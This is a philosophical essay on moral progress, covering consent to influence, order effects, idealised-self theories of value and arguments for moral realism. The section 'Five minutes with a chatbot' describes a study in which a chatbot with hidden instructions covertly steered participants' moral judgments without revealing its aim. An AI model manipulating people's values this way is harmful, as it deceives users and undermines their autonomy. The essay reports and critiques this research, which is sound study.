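Consenting to an influence on one's moral views doesn't make that influence a reason to hold them. Suppose a woman who wants to give up meat pays a hypnotist to make it disgust her. She agreed to the process and nobody has wronged her, but her disgust is not new evidence that eating meat is wrong.

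Some processes are difficult to judge in advance even for someone who knows the outcome. In another of Carlsmith's examples, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to regard bliss as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. You now care more about things other than pleasure, but you know that the machine would change your mind. Dismissing its users as addicts because of these signals would also count against our fondness for travel, good food and love, which produce reward signals of the same kind. The users can also point out that you have never tried the machine.

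The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices like this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about most. Her examples include having a first child and, hypothetically, becoming a vampire. Every vampire might tell you that it's wonderful, but they are judging by standards they acquired when they became vampires, while you would be judging by human standards without knowing what a vampire's life is like. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover who you would become. That may help you choose, but you still wouldn't know whether your new standards would be better than your old ones.

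### A method that works for any opinion

Another test is whether the same method could have produced any opinion. Carlsmith suggests that this would count against the method. If an orator convinces 90 per cent of his listeners whether his claim is true or false, the fact that he convinced you is no evidence either way. Suppose a less persuasive speaker convinces 60 per cent of her listeners when she is right and 20 per cent when she is wrong. If you start with a credence of 0.5 and she convinces you, your odds should rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a credence of 0.75.

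Carlsmith raises an objection to his own test. People grow attached to their home town, and would have grown just as attached to almost any other town if they had been born there. Much the same is true of families. Yet few of us think these attachments are mistakes. He adds that if there are no independent moral truths, we can't complain that a method of persuasion fails to track them.

The home town example is a weaker objection than it looks. A woman who loves Leeds needn't think that a man who loves Bristol is wrong about anything. But if she says that Leeds deserves better hospitals than Bristol, he can dispute that, and it counts against her that she would have said the opposite if she had grown up in Bristol. Most moral views are more like the claim about hospitals. Carlsmith's point about truth is harder to answer. An anti-realist would need a different reason to care about the test,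 perhaps that a method which can instil any view doesn't depend on what the person already values.

The test also misses some suspicious cases. The egoist novel may convert readers because of what it says, and an equally well-written novel with a different message might not persuade them. The result for the murder pill depends on what we count as the method. The pill itself produces only one opinion, but a chemist who can make it can presumably make pills that produce other opinions.

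### Finding out how it happened

Breakey objects that rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test", since it works only if the other person doesn't understand what is going on. This suggests testing a change of view by telling people how it happened and seeing whether they keep the new view. If Bob learned what Anna had left out, he would probably want to look at the facts about fetal development and think again. Betty's passion for her cause would fail this test.

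But some bad influences persist after people learn about them. Philosophers who said they knew about framing effects were no less subject to them, and many of Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants knew that a moral concern had affected how they judged the evidence and were content with that. Someone who had taken the murder pill might feel grateful for it. People can also drop a good view because its origin embarrasses them, although a bad origin doesn't make a view false.

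Sometimes people have no uninfluenced opinion to return to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive than if they hear that 10 per cent die. The surgeon has to mention one of these figures first, so any presentation of the risk frames it. A patient who finds out about the effect can't recover the decision they would have made without framing.

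This does not excuse a surgeon who deliberately picks wording to get her way. The encyclopedia compares her to a man on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

### Hearing the arguments in another order

A careful person who hears an argument for a claim and an argument against it should end up equally confident in the claim whichever argument comes first. If one argument multiplies the odds by four and the other halves them, someone who starts at 1:1 will finish at 2:1 in either order. When order makes a difference, as it did for the philosophers who read about trolleys, something besides the strength of the arguments has probably influenced people's views.

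Carlsmith suspects the order of people's experiences may also shape their values. In his example, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, so he moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have become a very different person. Carlsmith thinks this could be true even of someone who would eventually read every book and have every experience.

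We shouldn't reject every view that depends on the order in which arguments are presented. Few people can follow a proof if they read the last line first, and a reply may seem pointless to someone who hasn't yet heard the objection. Passing the test isn't enough either. The murder pill has the same effect whenever it is taken. More realistically, if a teacher assigns ten articles against eating meat and none in favour, her students may reach the same conclusion whatever order they read them in, because they will have read only one side.

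### Five minutes with a chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Hong Kong to which these tests can be applied. The 53 participants, whose average age was 23, read about eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, or a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They rated how immoral each was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each case, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of them rated all eight cases once more.

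In four of the conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's opinion about the case. It argued for a more lenient view if the first rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose at random. In the other four, a different chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

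| Conversation | Average immorality rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes from the first rating were statistically significant in the first two rows but not the third. Ratings of deserved punishment changed less consistently.

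Teng and colleagues report very large effects. For the stricter view, Cohen's d, which expresses a change in standard deviations, was 1.58 just after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later, although their abstract gives the second figure as 2.07. For the more lenient view, it was 0.83 and 1.05. The later ratings did not differ significantly from those made just after the conversation, although the paper concludes that the effects grew stronger over time. The effect size also depends on how it is calculated. Dividing the shift for the stricter view by the typical spread of participants' ratings gives about 0.95 at both times.

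The chatbot usually argued towards the middle of the scale, which is also a problem because extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people repeat them, even if nothing has influenced them. This doesn't explain the immediate changes, since similar ratings didn't change when the chatbot talked about something else. But two weeks later, high ratings from those unrelated conversations had fallen too, so the lasting effect may be smaller than it looks. Discussing a case for five minutes might also make people's opinions more moderate, whatever the chatbot argues. To rule this out, the study would have needed a chatbot that discussed the cases without taking a side, or one that argued towards the extremes.

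Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that the participants were unaware of the influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, since people can notice that someone is arguing for one side and still like them.

The chatbot's instructions were to make people stricter by raising considerations such as foreseeable harm and the duties of a role, and more lenient by raising motives, pressure and whether the damage was reversible. It had to raise these points, all of them proper in a moral discussion, through polite questions and without revealing which way it was pushing.

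Whether participants would have endorsed the process beforehand depends on how it was described to them. Most would probably have agreed to five minutes with a partner who raises points they had missed, but fewer would have agreed if told, just as accurately, that the partner's aim was to change their answer.

The chatbot does worse on the test of whether the method could have produced any opinion. The participant's first rating determined which way it argued, so its arguing for leniency was no evidence that the act was less wrong. But it used different considerations in each direction and shifted ratings by only about half a point to one and a half points on average, and nobody has shown that it could make people approve of murder. A good debating partner who always takes the other side might produce the same pattern.

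Teng and colleagues do not report telling participants about the secret instructions and asking them to rate the cases again, so we don't know whether the changes would survive disclosure. A participant who found out could reasonably still accept a point about the teacher's motives and ask what the chatbot had left out. But the changes may not have depended on secrecy. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and others in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

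The experiment also doesn't show whether the order of arguments matters, because each participant had only one conversation about each case. Researchers could give people both conversations about the same case, with half hearing the stricter side first. If both groups finished with the same rating, that would suggest people weigh the considerations and the original participants had heard only half of a discussion. If final ratings mostly followed whichever conversation came last, that would look more like steering.

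## The better-informed self as a standard

Someone who suspects they have heard only one side of a case can ask what they would think if they had heard everything relevant and had time to consider it. Many philosophers have turned this question into a standard, by which a change of moral view is progress if it brings a person closer to what they would value with full information, enough thought and self-knowledge.

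The proposal lets people be wrong about morality even if there are no independent moral facts. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) starts from a crude relativism, in which an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. On that view you could never be mistaken, so you could never improve. But if wrongness depends on what an idealised version of you would disapprove of, one with more information, more time to think or better self-knowledge, your present opinion can be wrong and you can correct it.

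An idealised self might only be a good guide to what is valuable, as an experienced doctor is a good guide to whether you have measles. Alternatively, its attitudes might make things valuable. Carlsmith examines this second idea, which he calls "idealizing subjectivism", in *On the limits of idealized values*. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, only if, and because that person would have certain attitudes towards it after idealisation. A realist could accept all of this except the "because", since she might think that anyone with full information would recognise what is valuable anyway.

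### Five versions

The main versions come from Roderick Firth (1952), Richard Brandt (1979), Peter Railton (1986), David Lewis (*Dispositional theories of value*, 1999) and Yudkowsky, whose theory is set out on Arbital. In all five, the idealised attitudes do more than indicate what is valuable.

| Theory | Whose attitudes count | What idealisation adds | What the attitudes settle |
|---|---|---|---|
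| Firth's ideal observer | Those of any ideal observer | Every non-moral fact, vivid imagination, impartiality, calm, consistency | What moral words mean |
| Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy | Each person's own | Repeated, vivid exposure to available facts and logic | Which desires are rational |
| Railton's ideal adviser | Those of a person's better-informed self, about the actual person | Full and vivid information, no errors of reasoning | What is good for that person |
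| Lewis's dispositional theory | "Ours" | Full imaginative acquaintance with the thing | What is a value |
| Extrapolated volition | Those of the person asking, as they are now | More facts, more arguments, more self-knowledge | What "right" refers to |

Firth's ideal observer is hypothetical and is not any particular person. On his account, to call an act wrong is to say that every ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. He therefore needs ideal observers to agree, because if one would condemn an act and another would not, the act would not be wrong by his definition.

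Brandt starts from an actual person who repeatedly pictures the relevant facts and sees which desires survive. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose his fear, without any argument about values, if he thought often enough about how rarely dogs bite. As Loeb (1995) explains, Brandt suggested replacing "the best thing to do" with "the rational thing to do", which he thought preserved everything that was clear in the older phrase. Brandt holds that an act is morally wrong if it would be forbidden by the moral code that fully rational people would support for their society.

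Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt asks only for established facts, while Railton and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick ask for full or perfect information. The difference matters when judging past moral views. A view that rested on an error nobody could yet correct might survive Brandt's procedure, but a fully informed adviser would recognize the error.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know this but might not be thirsty himself, so Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, which is clear fluids. Railton moves from a person's good to morality by asking what would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally.

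Lewis holds that to value something is to want to want it. His theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, which raises the question of whether different things would have been valuable if we had been different. He answers that his theory does not quite imply that they would have been, "but it comes too close for comfort".

Arbital tries to avoid Lewis's problem by comparing moral judgment to counting. People can miscount the apples on a table, and a pill that changed how they count would not change the number of apples. In the same way, "right" refers to the result of a very complicated calculation that the speaker's mind carries out imperfectly, and the murder pill would not change that result.

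But people with different minds may then mean different things by "right", and so may one person before and after a change. To assess the change, we have to choose between the idealised selves of the earlier and the later person. The earlier person's idealised self seems the better choice, because the idealised self of someone who has taken the pill might approve of taking it.

### Why idealise at all?

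In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked what reason anyone who denies independent truths about value could have to idealise, that is, to appeal to better-informed attitudes instead of actual ones. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out his argument and answers it. We put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and new batteries couldn't improve it. Similarly, informing our attitudes makes sense if they are supposed to track something. If they create value, Enoch sees no reason to prefer informed attitudes to the ones we have, except that the theory would otherwise give absurd results, and he thinks a theory needs more in its favour than plausible results.

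Lewis suggested that we already idealise in ordinary life when we are unsure whether something is good and try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume there is something to discover. He concedes that his argument doesn't affect philosophers who want to revise our ordinary ideas about value. Sobel notes that subjectivists have usually offered their theories as revisions of this kind, so the concession is large.

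Sobel also gives his own reason for idealising, which is that people need an accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who wants a thing only because they misunderstand it doesn't, in a sense, want that thing. He compares idealising to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, check that the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They don't need to know the favourite in advance, or even which flavour is which. They are trying to get an existing fact right, namely what each flavour tastes like, but the person's liking still determines which is best.

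Enoch also claims that subjectivists should start from people's actual desires, because only these connect a person's good to that person. Sobel finds this unconvincing, because visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good and don't feel that a desire based on the answer would be alien to them. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's defence works well for Alfred, who cared about his robot puppy only because he misunderstood what it was. It works less well for moral views, because Sobel is defending a theory of what is good for a person, and an accurate idea of an option may leave a moral question open. Two people could know exactly what an execution is like, for the prisoner and for everyone else, and still disagree about whether murderers deserve it. Most versions of the standard also require consistency, calm or self-control, but Sobel's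 ice cream test gives a subjectivist no reason to prefer a calm person's judgment to an angry person's if both know the same facts.

### One person, many lives

It may also be impossible for anyone to have full information in the sense these theories require. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of all the lives a person might lead. It would include, for example, how things would look to her if she had chosen a religious life, or any of various secular ones. She would need to understand each life as the person living it would, and also compare them.

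Some experiences make others impossible. Sobel gave the example of a first kiss when he criticised full-information theories in 1994. After a person has experienced a few possible first kisses, the next can't be what it would have been for someone who had never kissed anyone. Making her forget each experience before the next and restoring all the memories at the end might not solve this. If she remembered both a nun's certainty and being an atheist, the certainty might no longer feel like certainty.

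Vividness also causes difficulties. Velleman (1988) objected to Brandt that people can picture the same fact in different ways, with different effects on what they want. Someone may care more about a famine after seeing photographs than after seeing statistics, and neither is the only correct way to represent it. Allan Gibbard gave the example of an honest official who might start taking bribes if he vividly imagined what the money would buy. Few people would say that imagining this showed him what he had really valued.

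Rosati's other objection, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review, starts from the idea that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. A fully informed self might differ so much from the actual person that she would have no reason to listen to it. According to Rosati, full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that these ideals are themselves part of her motives, so a full-information theory can take them into account.

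The doubt about comparing lives matters less when we ask whether one particular change was progress. To judge whether a man improved by giving up meat, we need to know whether he would keep his new view if he learned more and thought longer, not how he would compare every life open to him. But someone still has to decide which facts and experiences are relevant, and people with different moral views will often decide differently.

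### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith thinks a fully informed being would need a mind far larger than a human one, though philosophers often write as if full information were a matter of reading a few more books. He imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, although it isn't conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal to anyone with a human mind. Carlsmith can create either this world or one where happy puppies play on the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be an extremely serious mistake.

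If the theory is right and a suitable procedure would turn Carlsmith into galaxy Joe, then galaxy Joe's preference determines what is valuable for Carlsmith. Carlsmith doubts that it does. We could also start with a dog or an ant and add information until we had a vast mind, but few people would consult that mind about whether to have the dog put down. It's hard to say why a vast mind that started as a human should have more authority over that human than one that started as a dog has over the dog.

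Carlsmith still trusts a more modest better-informed self, which he imagines as a ghost that can travel anywhere in space and time but is not much cleverer than he is. He would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something. His trust fades as he imagines the ghost becoming harder to understand. That is a problem for a standard that requires full information, since such a standard gives the most authority to the selves whose reasons we can least assess.

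### Who chooses the procedure?

A defender also has to say which procedures count as idealisation, since brainwashing clearly shouldn't. One answer is to use whichever procedure the person already favours. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who wants a colleague to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. Many theorists would say that her ideal self lacks the cruel desire. But her wish to be rid of it is also only a desire, so they need a further reason to give it priority. Harriet could also be wrong about procedures. Some people would choose one that protected their present beliefs from any new evidence.

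It would be circular to use the procedure that Harriet would favour if she were idealised, because we would first need to know how to idealise her. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one people would choose under the best voting system. We also cannot rely on Harriet's approval afterwards, for the same reason as with the murder pill.

Adding more checks doesn't end the problem either. Suppose what is valuable for you is what ten copies of you would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten checking every step. You could still ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or another group to check the checkers. In practice people can stop much earlier, because they only need advice that is better than their own present judgment. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested taking small steps and having the person approve each one first. This seems sensible,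 but different series of small steps can still lead to different results.

### Two books in either order

Suppose Nora is unsure how much more she owes her family and friends than she owes strangers. We can put her view on a scale from 0, where her family and friends always come first, to 1, where everyone's needs count equally. She starts at 0.5. She has £10,000, which could pay for her brother's training or save several strangers' lives. She will use the money to save the strangers if she ends up above 0.5, and give it to her brother if she ends up below.

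Nora is going to read two books. One defends impartiality, at position 1, and the other defends loyalty, at position 0. Neither contains false claims. She judges each book by the values she has when she opens it. If its position is no more than 0.5 from hers, she is impressed and moves halfway towards it. If it is further away, she is repelled and stays where she is.

If she reads the book on impartiality first, she moves to 0.75. The book on loyalty is now 0.75 away from her, so it seems selfish and she doesn't move. If she reads them in the other order, she moves to 0.25 and stays there, because the book on impartiality now seems cold. Reading both books again widens the gap between the two outcomes.

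| Which book comes first | Start | After the first book | After both | After reading each ten times, alternately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Loyalty | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |

The two final Noras know the same facts and have read the same arguments, but one saves the strangers and the other pays for her brother's training. Each may believe that the other's mistake began with the first book she read.

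A defender could object that an ideal reader would be open to both books. Suppose Nora always moves halfway towards the book she is reading. She now ends at 0.375 if the book on loyalty comes second, and at 0.625 if it comes first. What she does with the money still depends on the order, but now she sides with the book she read last. If she keeps alternating between the books, her view will swing between about 1/3 and 2/3 without settling.

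We could also require Nora to give each book a fixed weight, whatever order she reads them in, as a careful person does with evidence about a fact. But she would need to know how much weight each argument deserves, and her answer may depend on how much she already values loyalty. If there is no independent truth about that, we can't choose the weights by asking which ones lead to the truth.

We can measure the progress of the first version of Nora by how close she is to the end of her own path. If she starts with impartiality, her path ends very near 1. Her distance from that end is about 0.5 at the start, 0.25 after both books, and eventually almost nothing. If she starts with loyalty, her path ends very near 0, and the distance shrinks by the same amounts. By this standard she makes progress on both paths, although they lead in opposite directions.

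The random-walk objection applies here too, with Nora's final self in place of today's society. Whatever views she ends up with, her distance from them must reach zero. If she read the book on impartiality first only because the shop had sold out of the other, chance determined the direction of her progress.

The standard doesn't determine which book Nora should have read first, but it still excludes some kinds of drift. If she had moved to 0.75 because of a false statistic about charities, and would move back on learning the true figure, the change wouldn't count as progress.

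### Agreement among many paths

Nora's problem would be smaller if most paths led to the same view. If we could follow her along a thousand paths, where she read the books in different orders and discussed them with different friends, some of her views would probably be the same at the end of nearly every one. Carlsmith doubts that many of his own possible ideal selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as they could.

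We could therefore count a change as progress only if it brings a person closer to the end of nearly every suitable path. Nora can't make progress by moving along her scale, because each step towards one end takes her away from the other. But if she used to find cruelty to animals funny, and both final Noras find it horrible, she makes progress by giving up her old view.

A change can fail this test, so the standard isn't empty, as it would be if it relied on the end of a single path. Agreement between paths would also be some evidence that the result wasn't due to chance. If ten paths independently had an even chance of ending on either side of a question, they would all end on the same side only about once in 500 times (2 × (1/2)¹⁰).

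However, one person's possible paths all start from the same mind. If someone is cruel enough to begin with, all their paths might end in cruelty. To tell whether agreement between paths reflects anything beyond that person's character, we would need to compare people with very different starting points. Real people may agree more than Freivogel's simulated agents, which often ended in different places, but nobody has followed any person to the end of ideal reflection. Carlsmith also worries that a wrong idea might take over every path because it spreads easily through minds. And someone has to decide which procedures count as suitable, the problem Harriet raised.

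Yudkowsky uses the idea of agreement in coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for what a very powerful AI system should aim at. If one person's idealised wishes could turn out in many ways, he wants the system to leave options open and wait for people to decide. It should act on wishes that many idealised people share strongly and clearly, so a muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a firm one held by 10 per cent. He would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He would also give future selves more power to warn people today than to direct them towards a goal they can't understand. He says in the same essay that he is still revising these rules, and that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results.

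### Choosing instead of finding out

Carlsmith would not accept that an ideal self must have final authority, even given complete agreement. Suppose "good" means whatever you would believe to be good with full information. You then acquire full information and ask whether pleasure is good. By the definition, it is good if you believe it is, but what to believe is the question you started with. Carlsmith calls this attitude passive, because at every stage you look for an answer that someone else, even an ideal version of you, has already given.

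Carlsmith thinks people have to make some choices that create their values. A friend was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the murderous wizard in Harry Potter. Carlsmith replied that the friend could simply reject that self. What the friend would value under certain conditions is a fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

This is a reasonable answer to the friend, but it weakens the standard. If people can reject what they would value after any amount of reflection, their present choice is decisive, much as it was in the crude relativism that idealisation was meant to improve on. Carlsmith accepts that such choices are in a sense infallible, and admits he has no complete account of how they differ from arbitrary ones. Nora could still be wrong about how many lives her £10,000 would save, and she could ask both of her possible future selves for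 advice, but she would then have to choose between them.

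## Progress with and without moral facts

Before Nora chooses between her two possible future selves, she might ask whether one of them is right about what she owes to strangers. If moral realism is true, there may be an answer that doesn't depend on what either self thinks. If it is false, she needs to know what else "right" could mean. The same question applies to "improved" when we say that a society's moral views have improved.

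### Closer to the truth, or better in some other way

For a realist, moral views improve when they get closer to the truth, as people gain true moral beliefs or drop false ones. The main attraction of this position is that it allows for everyone to be wrong at once. Kelly and McGrath's random killer is mistaken even though his views are coherent and would survive any amount of reflection. A whole society that approves of slavery is mistaken too.

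But realists have to explain how anyone could find out which views are true, and Street's dilemma makes that hard. Sauer and colleagues describe another difficulty, which comes from believing in progress. If we have made moral progress, our ancestors were badly wrong about things they felt sure of, so we may be badly wrong now. A realist can accept this up to a point. Geographers have made many mistakes, which is a good reason to expect more mistakes in geography, but nobody expects to learn that the Earth is flat.

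Relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of a particular culture. Some of them conclude that moral progress makes no sense, because comparing two moral codes would require a standard outside both. Other relativists can allow progress by standards that a culture already has. For example, the founders of the United States declared that all men are created equal, but many of them owned slaves. When Americans abolished slavery in 1865, they came closer to meeting a standard their country had already declared.

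The hardest case for relativists is a reformer who rejects her culture's most basic standard. Suppose a culture's deepest principle is that birth determines a person's worth. For a relativist, a woman there who says that everyone is equal is wrong by definition until she has persuaded enough people to change the culture's standards. The change is wrong by the old standards and right by the new ones, and the relativist has no third standard to appeal to. It is also unclear whose standards count as the culture's. American slaves were part of American society, but they had never agreed that their masters should own them.

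Simon Blackburn is an expressivist, so he thinks that moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe moral facts. When he says that abolition was progress, he expresses a preference for the later outlook over the earlier one. He can condemn slavery in a society where everyone approves of it, because he disapproves of slavery itself, wherever it occurs. He can also admit that some of his views may be wrong. On his account, this roughly means that he would give them up if his outlook improved, for example if he became better informed or more sympathetic.

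In a 2007 article, the philosopher Andy Egan objected that some errors might survive every such improvement. He called these fundamental errors, and the random killer's error would be one. Blackburn can say that other people make fundamental errors, because he judges them by his own standards. But if his own errors are the views he would give up after improving, then a view he would never give up can't be an error. He would know in advance that he can't make a kind of mistake that everyone else can make, and nobody seems entitled to that assurance.

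An expressivist could reply that "improvement" is a moral word, so there might be improvements he would fail to recognise. This seems right, but it makes the worry hard to explain in expressivist terms. If he fears that there is a better outlook he could never come to endorse, he has to say which of his attitudes "better" expresses.

Philip Kitcher, a pragmatist, thinks that morality began as a remedy for what he calls altruism failures, in which members of a group ignore each other's needs and so cause conflict. In his view, people make moral progress by finding better remedies for such problems, not by approaching a goal, much as doctors can make progress against diseases without any idea of what a perfectly healthy person would be like. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer makes a similar comparison with wheels, which have improved enormously since prehistory even though a wheel can't be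 true or false.

Sauer considers several objections to views of this kind. Buchanan and Powell point out that people increasingly care about those who can't offer them anything in return, such as severely disabled people and animals. This looks like progress, but it isn't obvious how it helps a group to cooperate. Sauer suggests that people love their disabled relatives and will campaign for them, which is plausible but does little to explain concern for animals such as crabs. Catherine Wilson adds that a society may hold together very well by giving everyone a rigid role, as a caste system does.

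Amanda Roth broadens the idea by treating progress as problem-solving in general. Sauer replies that a government could solve teenage pregnancy by sterilising all minors. Roth answers that a solution must not create worse problems, and that what counts as a solution depends on other values. Sauer also mentions an ancient rule under which a man whose daughter had been raped could rape the rapist's daughter in return. He doubts that dropping this rule solved any problem except that the rule was wrong. Dropping it did solve a problem for the rapist's daughter, but the people who lived by the rule didn't count her suffering as a reason against it. A pragmatist therefore has to say whose problems matter, and the function of morality doesn't settle that.

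### Huemer's argument for moral facts

Huemer, whose list of liberal trends Hanson tried to explain by wealth, thinks that history supports the realist. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he uses "liberalism" for a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

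1. Over the centuries, many societies have moved towards liberal values on many different issues.
2. The changes fit together too well, and have gone on for too long in too many places, to be due to chance.
3. Explanations that leave out moral truth can't account for the whole pattern.
4. If liberal values are correct and people have some ability to recognise moral truths, this pattern is what we should expect.
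5. So there probably are moral truths, and liberal values are close to them.

To support the first premise, Huemer notes that slavery is now illegal in every country, although Aristotle saw nothing wrong with going to war to capture slaves. By modern standards no country was a democracy in 1800, and about half are now. Adultery, once punishable by death, is now grounds for divorce. He also cites the European murder rate, which fell from about 35 per 100,000 a year in 1300 to about 3 today, though stronger states may have caused much of that fall.

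The fourth premise needs an account of how people discover moral truths. Huemer accepts that culture and emotion produce most moral beliefs, but he thinks some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours, so they notice an error and argue against it. He doesn't think anyone sees the whole truth. In 1689, for example, John Locke defended toleration between religions but excluded atheists because he thought their promises meant nothing. Once people had accepted Locke's toleration, it was easier for others to extend it to atheists. Huemer expects reformers to win in the long run because they reason better than their opponents and tend to have influential jobs.

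Huemer argues that the injustice of slavery can explain its abolition even though injustice doesn't cause anything, because we can explain an event by showing that it was to be expected. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and slavery is seriously unjust, people will probably come to see that it is unjust. People tend to abolish practices they see as unjust, so abolition was likely. He adds that mathematical facts don't cause anything either, and people still know some of them.

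This answers the worry about causes, but a sceptic will deny that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and the account of reformers doesn't remove that doubt. Aristotle was about as intelligent and reflective as people get, and he used his great influence to defend slavery. Influential people also often profit from the practices that reformers attack.

### Wealth, trade, conquest and imitation

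Those who reject the third premise can offer several explanations. Hanson suggests that people may become more tolerant as their countries grow richer. Trade gives people a reason to deal fairly with strangers. Conquest and political pressure also spread moral views. Britain used its navy to suppress the Atlantic slave trade, and after the Second World War the Allies did much to shape the constitutions of Japan and West Germany. Movements also imitate each other. Many early American campaigners for women's rights had learned to campaign in the movement against slavery.

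Large societies may also need liberal values. Sauer and colleagues report an argument that liberal societies secure cooperation better, which makes them richer and less inclined to punish harshly, and that people everywhere are attracted to an outlook that protects them from violence. Sauer favours a longer story, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells without mentioning moral facts. In his account, the medieval Church's rules on marriage and the family weakened Europe's large kin groups, so people had to rely more on strangers and became more individualistic, more analytical and fairer to outsiders.

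Huemer replies to some of these explanations. He points out that biological evolution is far too slow to explain a change like the decline of racism in America in the 1960s. Against the explanation based on wealth, he says that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure, yet they oppressed everyone else. And if slavery disappeared because it didn't suit industrial economies, that wouldn't explain why torture, war and the exclusion of women from voting lost support in the same period. If each change had a separate explanation, it would be a great coincidence that they all went in the same direction.

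The reply about aristocrats isn't very strong, because the correlation Hanson relies on is between rich and poor countries, not between rich and poor people within one. The reply about coincidence is better, but it works only if the changes had separate causes. Suppose the nine trends that Huemer lists could be explained by chance, by the discovery of moral truths, or by shared causes such as wealth and imitation, and we begin with the credences in the first column of this table. If the direction of each trend were a separate matter of chance, all nine would be liberal only once in 512 times (1/2⁹). Suppose also that nine liberal trends had an even chance of occurring under each of the other two explanations.

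| Explanation | Credence before | Chance of nine liberal trends | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.40 | 1/512 | 0.003 |
| Discovery of moral truths | 0.30 | 1/2 | 0.499 |
| Wealth, imitation and other shared causes | 0.30 | 1/2 | 0.499 |

The trends almost rule out chance, which supports realism a little, but they don't favour realism over shared causes. For that, Huemer would have to show that the trends were less likely if only shared causes were at work than if realism were true. Both explanations could also be true, since wealth might have helped people think better. Even then, the trends alone wouldn't show that there were any moral truths to recognise.

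Timing is a problem for Huemer as well. Sauer notes that people have long been able to reason, and that influential people argued against bias long ago, so it is puzzling that most of these changes are so recent. Huemer can answer that moral knowledge builds up slowly, as scientific knowledge did. But historians explain the timing of the scientific revolution partly by printing and better instruments. If a realist also needs something like trade or wealth to explain why moral views changed when they did, then the rival explanations account for much of the change.

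Huemer doesn't treat every political trend as a discovery either. Sauer and colleagues mention a later article in which he argued that the move towards more redistribution and government regulation can't be explained that way. He may be right, but then a trend is evidence of moral truth only if something else distinguishes it from trends like that one. If we distinguish it by whether its results seem morally correct to us, we are back to judging the past by our own views.

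Sauer discusses a similar argument about individuals. People who go through a moral conversion often feel that something outside them forced them to see things differently, and a realist might say that this something was a moral fact. But people who convert to terrible views can feel the same way. The philosopher Bruce Waller, whom Sauer quotes, traces his own belief that it is wrong to make animals suffer to seeing *Bambi* at an impressionable age. He thinks he would happily eat meat if he had seen *Rambo* instead.

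### How much people disagreed to begin with

Sauer mainly objects that moral views have not converged, because people agreed about the basic ones all along. He cites research by Oliver Curry and colleagues, who searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral opinions about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting property. In 99.9 per cent of cases, people considered the cooperative behaviour good. Shalom Schwartz surveyed 25,863 people in 44 countries and found that they shared ten broad values, such as security, benevolence and tradition, though cultures differed in which values they stressed.

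Sauer agrees with Duncker that apparent moral disagreements mostly come from differences in circumstances or in beliefs about the facts. If so, a realist has little convergence to explain.

He also thinks that agreement of this kind counts against realism. Where there are objective facts to discover, he says, experts usually know many things that other people don't believe. Hardly anybody finds quantum mechanics intuitive, and most people have never accepted or even heard of its basic principles. Moral philosophers have no comparable discoveries, and most of what they know about right and wrong is familiar to everyone else. As Street argued, evolution could have given people these values whether or not they are true.

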